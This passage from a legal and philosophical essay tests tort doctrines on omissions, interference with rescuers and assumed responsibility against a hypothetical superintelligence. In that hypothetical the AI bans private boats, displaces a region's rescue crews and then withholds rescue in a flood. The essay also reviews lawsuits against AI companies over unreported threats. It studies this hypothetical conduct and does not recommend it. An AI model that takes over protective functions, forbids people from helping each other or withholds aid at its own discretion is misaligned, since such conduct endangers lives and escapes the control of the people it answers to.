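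Academic lawyers have mostly criticised how the court handled the question of knowledge. Katsampouka (2025), in *The Omissions Doctrine after Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, welcomes the interference principle but argues that foreseeability was a question of fact, which the court arguably should not have decided without a full trial. The judges had said that ten years of investigations had produced no evidence on the point and that a trial was unlikely to produce any.

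*Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, a case note from Lancaster University, makes a more basic criticism. It distinguishes whether the police made matters worse from whether they could have foreseen doing so. The Supreme Court answered yes to the first question and no to the second, but it adopted a version of the interference principle that conflates them. A careless reader could conclude that the police did not make matters worse because they didn't know about Kendall. The note warns that later courts might also make the opposite mistake of thinking that the more foreseeable the harm was, the more the defendant made matters worse.

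That second mistake would badly distort how we judge a superintelligence. Because a superintelligence foresees nearly everything, it would seem to make matters worse wherever anyone got hurt, even where it had never displaced anyone. The note avoids this by separating two questions. How much the superintelligence knew doesn't affect whether it stopped the fishermen from rescuing people, but it does affect whether it is liable for doing so.

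### Two later rulings

The Court of Appeal applied the interference principle in *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Esengul Woodcock* (Holroyde, Stuart-Smith and Baker, 2025). In March 2015, a neighbour rang the police to say that Woodcock's former partner, who had threatened to kill her, was loitering outside her house and would probably attack her when she left for work. The call handler said that officers would go straight round. Nobody warned Woodcock, and her former partner stabbed her repeatedly as she was about to get into her car. She survived with severe injuries. Her lawyers argued that if the call handler hadn't reassured the neighbour, the neighbour would have warned her.

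The judges said Woodcock needed evidence that the police knew, or had reason to know, that the neighbour intended to protect her, and that their conduct deflected the neighbour from doing so. Woodcock had evidence of neither. The neighbour had told the call handler that she didn't have Woodcock's new phone number and didn't really want to get involved.

In a case the same judges heard alongside hers, lawyers for two abused children argued that a detective who neglected an investigation had kept better-qualified officers from taking it over. The judges treated the detective's conduct as a failure to act. They also rejected as speculation the claim that the children's family would have looked into the matter themselves. Claimants therefore have to show more than that someone else might plausibly have helped.

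The second ruling concerns a protector that has extensive powers but has displaced nobody. In *Sintes v LB Tower Hamlets* (Stuart-Smith, 2026), Eva Sintes was 36 weeks pregnant when she broke her ankle tripping over metal poles, presumably left by a market trader, on the pavement at Whitechapel Market in London. The local council licensed the traders, set the conditions on which they worked and could remove stalls left out after trading. A county court judge held the council liable, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision in June 2026.

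Hutchison and Prager (2026) explain in *The Dekagram* that the appeal judges asked what would have happened if the council had done nothing. The trader could still have left the poles on the pavement, so the council had not made Sintes any worse off. Erridge (2026) notes in *Public Authorities, Omissions and the Limits of Liability* that the council's powers to prosecute traders and revoke their licences did not give it enough control over them to create a duty either. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would not have to rescue everyone in the region merely because it could. The council's position might have been different if its inspections had led Transport for London, the authority responsible for the pavement, to stop clearing it.

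### The American rule

American law also has no general duty to rescue strangers, but it has long had separate rules about preventing others from giving aid. They appear in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American law that courts often follow but don't have to. Section 326 applies to someone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving aid that another person needs to avoid physical harm. Section 327 applies to someone who negligently prevents such aid, if he knows or has reason to know that the third person is giving it or is ready to give it. Under either section, he is liable for physical harm caused by the lack of that aid.

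A California appeal court relied partly on section 327 in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). A man was threatening Darrell Soldano with a gun in a saloon. Another customer ran across the road to the Circle Inn and asked the bartender to call the police or let him call them. The bartender refused both, and the gunman shot Soldano dead. The trial court dismissed a claim by Soldano's son, but the appeal court sent it to trial. It stressed that the bartender didn't have to rescue anyone himself. He only had to make the call or let the customer, who was trying to help, make it. The court limited this duty to places open to the public, so a householder may still refuse to let a stranger in to use the phone.

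Valerie Tindall would probably have lost under these rules too. Section 326 wouldn't have helped her, because the police didn't intend to stop Kendall from warning drivers. Section 327 would have applied only if they had reason to know he was ready to warn them.

The American rules fit some ways of displacing a rescuer better than others. If a ban on private boats is in force during the flood, the superintelligence is deliberately stopping fishermen who are ready to help. Section 326, as worded, applies however good the reason for the ban. But if the rescue service closed years ago because the superintelligence did the work better, no crew is ready to set out. The English principle is easier to apply here, because it requires only that the defendant did something that put off or prevented other help.

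### If the police had known

The fact that defeated Valerie Tindall's claim would be missing from the flood case, because the superintelligence would know exactly whom it had displaced. It gave the order to keep the boats ashore and took over the crews' work. It would also know that people in the water needed help and that most of those who used to provide it were gone. The families would not have to guess, as Woodcock's lawyers did, whether anyone else had meant to help, because the old services had saved 900 people in flood after flood.

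A court might still hesitate where protection was lost because a council chose to close a rescue service. Kendall stopped warning drivers within minutes of calling the police, and nobody thought he was wrong to leave. A council debates the budget before closing a service and can change its mind later. The judges in *Tindall* didn't have to say whether such a decision would count as the defendant's interference or as the council's own choice. Their remark that the mere arrival of the police was enough to count as interference favours the families, but it concerned an injured man at a roadside rather than a council with time to deliberate.

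None of these cases settles whether a court should judge a superintelligence by what it could foresee or by what a reasonable person could. Suppose a retired sailor would have taken his dinghy out to help if the superintelligence had not been there, but never told anyone. Police officers couldn't be expected to guess this, but a superintelligence might work it out from his habits.

As McBride and Bagshaw word it, the interference principle covers help from "someone else", so it may not cover victims who gave up protecting themselves, such as a woman who sold her own boat because the superintelligence always came. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Old Chestnuts, New Problems* (2025) argues that courts should extend the principle to such cases. It borrows an example from the lawyer Donal Nolan, in which a drowning swimmer swims away from the shore towards someone he thinks is coming to rescue him. The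 extension seems right. In the imagined version of *East Suffolk*, the board would have had to pay for destroying the landowner's own temporary wall. If diverting a person is not materially different from diverting an object, it shouldn't matter that the person diverted is the victim.

The rescue crews were independent until the superintelligence took them over. Looking at the activity as a whole therefore answers another defence it could raise, that the crews had become part of its own organisation and it is no more liable for keeping them at home than a coastguard is for misdirecting its own helicopter. The requirement of separate legal persons creates a different problem, because a superintelligence isn't a legal person in English law today. The families would have to sue whoever owned or ran it, and they might find nobody to sue if it answered to no one.

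The legal baseline also has the weakness that the case of Franz and Hans exposed. If the superintelligence could prove that a rival AI would have closed the old services anyway, it might escape liability. A court's decision that nobody was made worse off therefore doesn't settle whether banning the boats was doing harm.

The 100 people whom the old services would also have failed to save are like the landowners in *East Suffolk*. Leggatt and Burrows say that helping for a while and then stopping does not by itself create a duty to continue, so these people's families would need to rely on one of the exceptions to the rule.

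But nobody can tell which of the dead are the 100 who would have drowned anyway. English courts normally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and there is an 86% chance that each victim was one of the 600. If a court accepted that figure as proof, it could award all 700 families full compensation, rather than the six-sevenths they would get under the Dutch method. The reasoning in *Capital and Counties* would help the families even more, because the superintelligence would have to prove that a particular victim would have drowned anyway.

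## When a protector has assumed responsibility

If a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown, nobody excuses him on the grounds that the swimmer is no worse off than on an empty beach, because he had taken on the job of saving swimmers. The superintelligence would be offering the same excuse if it told two groups of people that it took nothing from them. The 100 people whom the old services would not have saved lost nothing when those services closed, and others lost their protection because the council freely cut its own crews.

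If the superintelligence assumed responsibility for the region, it owed people a rescue even if it had never displaced anyone.

### A bank reference and its descendants

The English doctrine began with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a dispute about money that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. Its bank asked the client's bankers, Heller & Partners, who replied that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client then went into liquidation, and Hedley Byrne lost more than £17,000. Hedley Byrne had no contract with Heller, but the judges held that someone who undertakes to use a special skill for another person can owe that person a duty of care if that person relies on the skill. Heller still won, because it had stated that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

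Courts have since applied the idea to physical safety. Leggatt and Burrows describe an assumption of responsibility as an express or implied promise, made by words or conduct, to take care to protect someone. They add that the duty can come with a role, as when a doctor takes on a patient.

The American rules are more detailed. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. If he does it carelessly, he is liable for physical harm when his carelessness increased the risk or when the harm resulted from the other person's reliance. Section 324A extends this to third parties, such as the tenants of a landlord who hires a safety inspector. It also makes a careless provider liable if he undertook to perform a duty that the person he was helping owed to the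 third party. Sections 42 and 43 of the newer Restatement (Third) restate these rules with some changes.

The differences in wording affect the 100. If a woman's risk was no greater under the superintelligence, section 323 requires her family to show that she died because she relied on it. They can hardly show this if she would also have drowned under the old services. Section 42, read literally, requires only that she or someone else relied on the superintelligence to take reasonable care. Section 324A might help her family even without reliance or increased risk, if the council had a legal duty to rescue her and the superintelligence undertook to perform it.

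Section 44 of the Restatement (Third) applies to someone who takes charge of a person who is in danger and helpless. The rescuer may stop helping, but must not leave the person worse off than before and, if the person is in imminent peril of serious harm, must take reasonable care about that peril before stopping. A superintelligence that has winched a man halfway up from a roof therefore can't lower him back into the flood, even if it has decided that people should be more self-reliant. The section is less useful to people the superintelligence never reached, since it is hard to say that it had taken charge of them.

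### What counts as an undertaking

In *Kent v Griffiths*, a doctor treating a woman for an asthma attack at her home phoned for an ambulance at 4.25 pm. During two further calls, the call handler said it would arrive within a few minutes, but it didn't arrive until 5.05. By then the woman had stopped breathing, and she suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held that the ambulance service had assumed responsibility for her. It also accepted that without the false assurances she would have gone to hospital by car and arrived in time.

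The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). A woman phoned the emergency number and said her former partner was coming back to kill her. The call needed a response within about five minutes, but a call handler logged it at a lower priority. About 15 minutes later the woman rang again, and the handler heard her scream. The police found her stabbed to death. The court dismissed the negligence claim by five votes to two. The call handler had promised only to pass the call on to South Wales Police and had not said how quickly they would come.

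A person who hears that help is minutes away has more reason to stay where she is than one who hears only that someone will pass on her message. The difference matters, though it is uncomfortable that so much should depend on what someone happened to say on the phone. If the superintelligence tells everyone on a roof to wait for its craft, and the craft never come, their families have a case like *Kent*.

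If the superintelligence sent no message, the families would have to argue that its ten successful rescues amounted to a promise by conduct. English courts would probably resist this argument, because helping for a while doesn't by itself create a duty to continue. In *Tindall*, Leggatt and Burrows also could not see how the police could have assumed responsibility to a motorist with whom they had never communicated. But a superintelligence that has run a region's flood protection for years will have told nearly everyone there where to wait, and perhaps that they no longer need boats.

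### A lighthouse and a school crossing

A regular habit doesn't become a duty just because other people rely on it. The people of Königsberg are said to have set their watches by Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk, but he didn't wrong them if he stayed at home.

*Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) shows what that might be. A lighthouse run by the US Coast Guard went dark, and a tug ran aground, damaging its cargo. The US Supreme Court said the Coast Guard had not been obliged to provide a lighthouse. But once it had provided one and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take care to keep the light working and, if the light failed, to repair it or warn them. The Coast Guard meant sailors to rely on the light, whereas Kant didn't take his walk so that his neighbours could tell the time. People are likewise supposed to rely on the rescue craft, especially if the superintelligence wanted them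 to stop rescuing each other.

Sometimes the person who relies on a protector is not the person who gets hurt. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), a mother in New York walked her young son to school for two weeks and saw a police crossing guard at a busy junction every day. She then took a job and let him go alone. One day the guard was ill, the police sent no replacement, and a taxi hit the boy and left him with severe brain damage. New York's highest court upheld the city's liability. Although the boy had made no decision about the guard, his mother had relied on the guard being there and would otherwise have crossed the road with her son.

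The council in the flood case is in the mother's position. It might have kept its rescue crews if it had not believed the superintelligence would always come. If the superintelligence assured the council that the crews were no longer needed, the council relied on that assurance on behalf of everyone in the region. Residents' families can then argue that the superintelligence had a duty to continue its rescues, even if they had never heard of the assurance.

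### Control

A defendant can also owe a duty because it controls a dangerous person or thing. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), prison officers took young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour, where seven of them escaped at night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty of care because its officers controlled the boys. Leggatt and Burrows explain *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955) in the same way. In that case, a three-year-old ran out of a council nursery school into the road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him.

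In *Goldman v Hargrave*, an Australian case decided by the Privy Council, lightning set fire to a tree on a man's land, and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. He hadn't started the fire, but he had a duty to take care to stop it from spreading. The judges measured this duty by what each landowner could reasonably manage, so they would expect less of someone frail or poor than of someone with ample means. By that standard, a superintelligence that operated the region's dams and sluices would have to do a great deal.

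Controlling a rescue is different from controlling the danger. In the fire brigade cases, the Court of Appeal said that an officer who takes command of fighting a fire doesn't thereby assume responsibility to the building's owner, even if the owner relies on him. Leggatt and Burrows also treat the power to control a danger as not enough to create a duty if the defendant never used it. The argument about control failed in *Tindall* because the police had never controlled the ice itself. Doughty Street Chambers' *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)*, a comment by the losing side's barristers, calls this harsh and points out that the court left open whether taking control of a hazard on a public road could ever create a duty.

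The legal scholars Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel went further, arguing that the police owe a duty to people they know to be at special risk, because the police are the main body entitled to use force against criminals and a victim usually can't protect herself. Their argument would also fit a superintelligence that had become everyone's only protection. But Leggatt and Burrows held that it could not be reconciled with *Michael*, and Tofaris and Steel had accepted that *Michael* would have to be abandoned.

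### Watching without promising

English courts are particularly reluctant to find an undertaking in the ordinary work of a public authority. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), a mother and her two sons, one of them severely disabled, lived next door to a family that harassed and attacked them for years. The council knew about this, and its social workers were monitoring the boys. The Supreme Court held that the council had not assumed responsibility for protecting them. Lord Reed reasoned that investigating and monitoring the boys was not a service on which they or their mother could be expected to rely. He accepted that a council might assume responsibility while carrying out its statutory functions, but a claimant would have to point to something in the council's conduct towards them.

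The court applied the same approach to two more children in *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023). Surrey's social workers had investigated reports that a girl was being abused and planned to take legal advice about care proceedings, but did not follow through. In the case heard with hers, Wolverhampton's council had looked after a disabled boy for short periods with his parents' agreement and then let him go home, where his parents abused him. The court held that neither council had assumed responsibility for protecting the child from abuse at home. Doughty Street Chambers considers *Poole* and *HXA* very restrictive.

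These rulings protect a superintelligence that forecasts floods and watches the river but has never offered to rescue anyone. They offer less protection to one that has pulled 1,000 people out of the water ten times, because people do rely on being rescued. English law still wouldn't treat that general reliance as enough to create a duty, since people rely on the fire brigade in the same way and it owes them no duty in negligence to come.

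### Joshua DeShaney

American constitutional law draws a similar line, established in a case about a boy named Joshua DeShaney. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received repeated reports that Joshua's father was beating him. The county took Joshua into temporary custody in 1983 but returned him a few days later. A caseworker visited the home about once a month and noted the boy's injuries. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

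In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive people of life or liberty without due process of law, but the majority held that it doesn't require a state to protect them from each other. The majority also reasoned that Joshua was no worse off after the county returned him to his father than if it had never intervened.

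The court recognised an exception for people in custody. A state that locks someone up in a prison or a mental institution must provide for his basic needs, including safety, because it has taken away his freedom to provide for himself. The duty doesn't come from the state's knowledge of the danger or from its stated wish to help.

Justice Brennan's dissent resembles the argument about displacement. Wisconsin had told citizens, doctors and the police to report suspected child abuse to one department. If that department did nothing, nobody else would step in. Brennan thought the state had in effect confined Joshua to his father's house by channelling all help through an office that didn't act. On his reasoning, a superintelligence that became a region's only rescuer would owe people something like what a prison owes its inmates. The majority did not accept Brennan's argument, because nobody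 had legally confined Joshua to the house.

Lower courts based a further exception, known as state-created danger, on the majority's remark that Wisconsin had not created the dangers Joshua faced or made him more vulnerable to them. *Ross v. United States* (1990) closely resembles the flood case. A 12-year-old boy fell into Lake Michigan, and lifeguards, firefighters and volunteers with diving equipment were ready to go in after him. The county reserved underwater rescues for its own divers, so a sheriff's deputy stopped them and threatened to arrest volunteers who tried. The boy died. A federal appeal court let the claim against the county proceed. In *Kneipp v. Tedder* (1996), another appeal court also let a claim proceed after Philadelphia police let a man go home ahead of his very drunk wife and then sent her on alone in the cold.

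Most federal appeal courts accept some version of this doctrine, though they usually require conduct that "shocks the conscience", which is much worse than carelessness. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, declined to adopt it in *Fisher v. Moore* (2023), citing the Supreme Court's growing reluctance to recognise rights that the Constitution doesn't mention. As of 2025, the Supreme Court had neither approved nor rejected the doctrine. It applies only to governments and people acting for them, so it normally wouldn't cover a privately run superintelligence.

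### Companies that watch for danger

AI companies already monitor their users for signs of violence, and victims have begun to sue them for not acting on what they found. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. According to complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), an automated OpenAI system had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". The complaints say that a safety team recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled it and deactivated the account, after which she opened another.

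According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026), OpenAI says it did not report her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for reporting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure.

The first federal suits date from April 2026, and more followed in September, including one by British Columbia. OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits. It argues that the suits belong in a British Columbian court because they concern the province's policing, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province argued in November that the case should stay in California because the chat logs and the company's review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must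 Stay In US*). These arguments are about where to hold the trials and leave open whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

Assumed responsibility is an awkward basis for such a duty. The pupils at Tumbler Ridge didn't know that OpenAI was watching the account, so they couldn't have relied on it. And by the reasoning in *Poole*, monitoring someone is not a promise to protect other people from her. The families may do better with *Tarasoff*, which the law professor Anat Lior discusses. A patient told his therapist at the University of California that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty comes from the therapist's relationship with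 the patient, so the victim needn't have relied on the therapist.

Lior (2026), in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, finds the case for extending the *Tarasoff* duty to warn to AI companies appealing. These companies have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, so they have less reason not to warn someone. But even trained clinicians find violence hard to predict, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would report many harmless people. This objection would be weaker against a superintelligence that forecasts well.

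*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A widow's suit over the shooting, summarised in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), alleges that OpenAI either ignored the warning signs or never built the means to recognise them. The second possibility matters because if only companies that monitor their users had a duty to act, a company could escape the duty by not monitoring them.

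One case does involve something like a promise. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces part of a complaint that an anonymous woman filed in a California state court that April. She alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, and that an employee restored it the next day. She later reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised "appropriate action" and did nothing. If she can prove this, her position is closer to that of the asthma patient in *Kent* than to that of the Tumbler Ridge families, although she would still have to show that the promise led her to act differently or increased the danger. *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*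 (The Decoder) reports that she has also asked for an injunction to keep him off ChatGPT.

Several other suits raise the issue less directly. In a suit against Google, a father says that the company flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the young man took his own life, but never restricted it. In October 2026, the parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy sued in San Francisco. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT failed to alert them in the 23 days between his asking about suicide and his death. Courts have ruled in two further cases, but on other questions. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue against OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that he was deciding whether it duplicated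 a state court case. The May 2025 ruling against Character.AI, described in Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), allowed claims that a chatbot was defective, and the parties later settled.

OpenAI's statements since the Tumbler Ridge shooting may change its position. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* notes that the company has committed to notifying the authorities of credible threats. If a police force now decides it needn't look for such threats itself, a future victim could argue that the police relied on OpenAI, as the mother in New York relied on the crossing guard.

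### Promises, expectations and vulnerability

The law is reluctant to impose duties on rescuers partly because such duties could be burdensome and discourage people from helping. Morally, people may owe each other more. The simplest moral basis for assumed responsibility is a promise. A superintelligence that promised to rescue everyone must do so unless they release it from the promise or something very serious prevents the rescue, and it owes this to the 100 as much as to the 600.

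Most real protectors never make such a clear promise, so the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account is useful. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he derives the duty to keep promises from broader duties about the expectations we create in others. He imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, one who has lost his spear on the far side and one who has lost his boomerang. The spear's owner leads the other man to believe that he will get his boomerang back if he throws back the spear. It would be wrong for the owner to take the spear and walk off, even though the two men share no custom of promising. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence couldn't excuse itself by saying that promising is a human custom it never agreed to.

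Scanlon distinguishes a duty to prevent loss from a duty of fidelity. The first applies if you have intentionally or carelessly led someone to expect that you will do something, and she will suffer a significant loss if you don't. You must then take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, but a timely warning may be enough. The stricter duty of fidelity applies if you deliberately assured her that you would do it, knowing that she wanted the assurance, and you both understood this. You must then do it unless she agrees otherwise or you have a special justification.

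In the flood case, a superintelligence that never promised anything might meet the duty to prevent loss by giving notice after the third flood, if the region could rebuild its rescue service before the eleventh. Notice on the morning of the eleventh would come too late to help. If the superintelligence had assured the council that it would always come, even years of notice wouldn't release it unless the council agreed.

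Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's account of promising is circular. A promise is supposed to bind me because it gives you confidence that I will act, but you are confident partly because you think the promise binds me. The objection is weaker where people have another reason for confidence, such as ten floods in which no one died. But then their confidence begins to resemble that of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, and we need to ask whether the superintelligence meant people to rely on it.

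In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have special responsibilities to people whose interests are vulnerable to what we do, even if we have promised them nothing and they expect nothing from us. These responsibilities are stronger the more we can affect those interests. On his view, parents have a special responsibility to their children because the children depend on them, and breaking a promise is wrong because someone has made herself vulnerable by relying on it. If nobody else can reach a woman on a flooded roof, she is about as vulnerable to the superintelligence's choices as anyone can be.

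Goodin's theory treats all 700 alike, which is an advantage because nobody can tell the 600 from the 100. But it also makes the superintelligence responsible for people in a region it has never entered, when it alone can save them. That removes most of the difference between a lifeguard's responsibility and that of a stranger on the beach. Someone who thinks that taking on a job changes what we owe will want to combine Goodin's view with Scanlon's.

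Goodin also worried about dependence itself. He thought a relationship is open to exploitation when one side has more power, the weaker side needs something it can get only from the stronger, and the stronger side can withhold it at will. A region with only one rescuer, which is free to decide whether to come, meets all these conditions. Goodin thought the stronger party must protect the dependent people for now, and that we should also change the arrangement so that they depend on it less.

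### Whether a disclaimer would help

Suppose that before every flood the superintelligence had told residents that it might rescue them but promised nothing. It could then argue that it never assumed responsibility for rescuing them, and *Hedley Byrne* gives that defence its best support. Heller's disclaimer defeated the claim because a bank can hardly be assuming responsibility in a letter in which it refuses to accept any. The agency could have ignored the reference, asked elsewhere or refused to give the client credit.

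Courts are much less willing to enforce disclaimers against people who had no such choice. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support. The chimney later collapsed. He had disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, but the House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because buyers of such houses can seldom afford a second survey and surveyors know that buyers rely on the first. English legislation goes further, and since 1977 has barred businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A notice may still help to show that a business never undertook to provide a service.

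In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the agreement and listed features that make such terms suspect, though not all of them have to be present. For example, the service is a practical necessity, the provider offers it to the public, its importance gives the provider much greater bargaining power, customers can't pay more for better protection, and they place themselves under the provider's control. A superintelligence that is the only source of rescue for a whole region has nearly all of these features.

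A protector can excuse itself by warning people not to rely on it, but only while they can still arrange other protection. If the superintelligence had told the council that rescue was never guaranteed, the council might have kept its rescue crews. If the council had cut them anyway, with good information and the money to keep them, the superintelligence could argue strongly that it had misled no one. Ten years later, the same warning would come too late for people stranded on their roofs in a flood, because there would be no crews left to call.

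The superintelligence's warnings must also match its conduct. If it warns people not to count on it but privately tells the council that more boats would be a waste of money, the council will reasonably believe the private advice. And if it forbids private boats, no warning can release it from responsibility, because people in the flooded region can't go out and rescue each other while the ban is in force. Similarly, a prison that posts a notice saying meals are not guaranteed still has a duty to feed its inmates, because they can't go out and buy food.

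## Whether a ruler can merely allow harm

A superintelligence that has taken over a region's policing, medicine and flood rescue is in a position more like a government's than a lifeguard's. Some legal theorists argue that for a government, allowing harm is as bad as doing it. If they are right, and if the same goes for the superintelligence, it is answerable for all 700 deaths as though it had caused them, including the 100 that the old services would not have prevented.

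### Two packages of policies

The best-known version of the argument comes from Sunstein and Vermeule's *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2006). They ask readers to assume that each execution deters 18 murders. A government then has a choice between two packages of policies. Package A contains measures such as prison sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If the government picks Package A, it knowingly picks the one under which more people die.

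Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a government always has some policy on murder, so it acts whichever policy it chooses. They are replying to opponents of the death penalty, who usually distinguish executions, which the state carries out, from murders, which it fails to prevent. They imagine an absolute monarch who has defined murder, fixed the penalties and set the limits of self-defence. When her subjects kill each other, she says that she would rather not intervene and that, like any private person, she doesn't have to. Sunstein and Vermeule call this farcical, because the rules she has already set help determine how many people die.

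They also ask why we draw the distinction for private people. Someone who injures others usually shows a worse character than someone who fails to help them. A general duty to help would leave people little freedom to live their own lives. And a legal system could hardly examine every occasion when one person might have helped another. They argue that these reasons give little support for applying the distinction to a government. Officials can't complain that we invade their liberty when we ask them to prevent rapes or workplace deaths.

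Sunstein and Vermeule think that even if a government can be said to omit something, the omission may be as bad as an act, particularly when the government helped create the danger. The government is never a bystander to a murder, because its penalties influence whether people kill and its laws limit how victims may defend themselves.

The superintelligence looks much like the monarch. Before the eleventh flood, it chose between a policy of rescuing people and one of holding back, knowing how many would die under each. It had also made the rule about who may take a boat out.

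But if this argument applies to a superintelligence, it also permits the superintelligence to kill. If a ruler's failures to save people are as bad as its killings, then its killings are no worse than its failures to save people, and it may kill one resident whenever that saves two. *Killing in Good Conscience*, a reply to the article, raises a similar objection, that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state and not only executions. Sunstein and Vermeule do say that rejecting the distinction only begins the analysis, and that a policy's other drawbacks still count. Even so, it seems unwise to have the most powerful agent in the region adopt this principle so that it can be held responsible for a flood.

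### What became of the 18 murders

The figure of 18 murders deterred per execution came from what Sunstein and Vermeule called a leading study, which used data from 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996. Other studies they cited put the number at 14 or 5. They acknowledged that critics had attacked this research, but assumed the finding was true in order to discuss the moral question.

Their article prompted the economist Justin Wolfers and a colleague to recheck the data behind the estimate. When they made one change to how the model measured a state's politics, the result went from 18 lives saved per execution to 18 lives lost. Sunstein and Vermeule conceded in the same issue of the journal that they did not know whether anyone had shown deterrence. Justice Scalia nevertheless cited their article in a 2008 Supreme Court case about lethal injection. Sunstein and Wolfers then wrote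 a newspaper article together. In their published notes to it, *Further Notes on the Sunstein and Wolfers Death Penalty Op-Ed*, they say that, on the best reading, the data do not establish a deterrent effect.

The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reached a similar view. It found that the existing studies are "not informative" about whether executions raise the number of murders, lower it or leave it unchanged, and it recommended that nobody use them to decide policy. None of the studies took account of how severely each state punished murderers it did not execute. They also made implausible assumptions about what potential murderers know of the risk of execution, which even a well-informed researcher finds hard to calculate. The report added that this lack of evidence favours neither side.

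The moral argument was conditional on deterrence, so it stands without the estimate of how much executions deter. Sunstein and Wolfers still thought that a strong deterrent effect, if demonstrated, would support a plausible argument for executions.

The superintelligence can't appeal to this kind of doubt, since it knew from ten floods that its rescues worked. The death penalty is also a hard case because the state has to kill someone to prevent the 18 murders, whereas the superintelligence could have saved everyone in the flood without harming anybody. A reader can therefore reject everything Sunstein and Vermeule say about executions and still think the superintelligence should have sent its craft.

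### Having to act in order not to harm

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein (2011) answers these arguments one by one. He accepts that states have duties to help people but denies that these duties weigh as much as a state's duties not to harm people. He begins with a police officer who can reach five drowning people only by driving over a man lying in the road with a broken leg. She may not do it, and her being on duty makes no difference. State action is the action of people working on the state's behalf, so we should expect the ordinary distinction between doing and allowing harm to apply unless someone shows that states are special.

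Sunstein and Stephen Holmes try to show this in *The Cost of Rights* (1999). A state that wants to avoid imprisoning innocent people has to pay for courts and for inspectors who check that the police follow the rules on arrest. Its duty not to harm the innocent therefore requires as much action as its duty to protect people from criminals, and Holmes and Sunstein conclude that the two duties don't differ in kind.

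*Doing, Allowing, and the State* accepts the facts but rejects the conclusion, because the facts are a problem only for someone who equates doing harm with acting. Foot had already refused to equate the two. If a driver has accidentally mounted the pavement and doesn't steer away from the pedestrian in front of her, she kills him rather than merely letting him die. Likewise, a state that jails an innocent man harms him, however much it would have cost to avoid the mistake.

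This reply also applies to a superintelligence, because it doesn't depend on what states are like. A superintelligence with thousands of heavy craft in the air must constantly steer them away from people. If it stopped steering them and one landed on a house, it would have done harm. Failing to send a craft to a flooded village would still only be allowing harm.

Hosein also argues that both packages involve plenty of government activity, but only Package B involves killing anyone. The most we can say about Package A is that fewer people would have died if the state had chosen differently. The same is true of the officer who refuses to drive over the injured man, and she doesn't kill the five who drown. This seems right, and it supports the view that a superintelligence can merely allow harm. A decision to hold back doesn't become a killing merely because an agent with an alternative adopted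 it in advance as a policy.

But the reply doesn't address what else the policy included. The monarch's defence sounds absurd more because she had already limited how her subjects could defend themselves than because she had a choice. The superintelligence's policy similarly included a ban on boats.

### Murderers and floods

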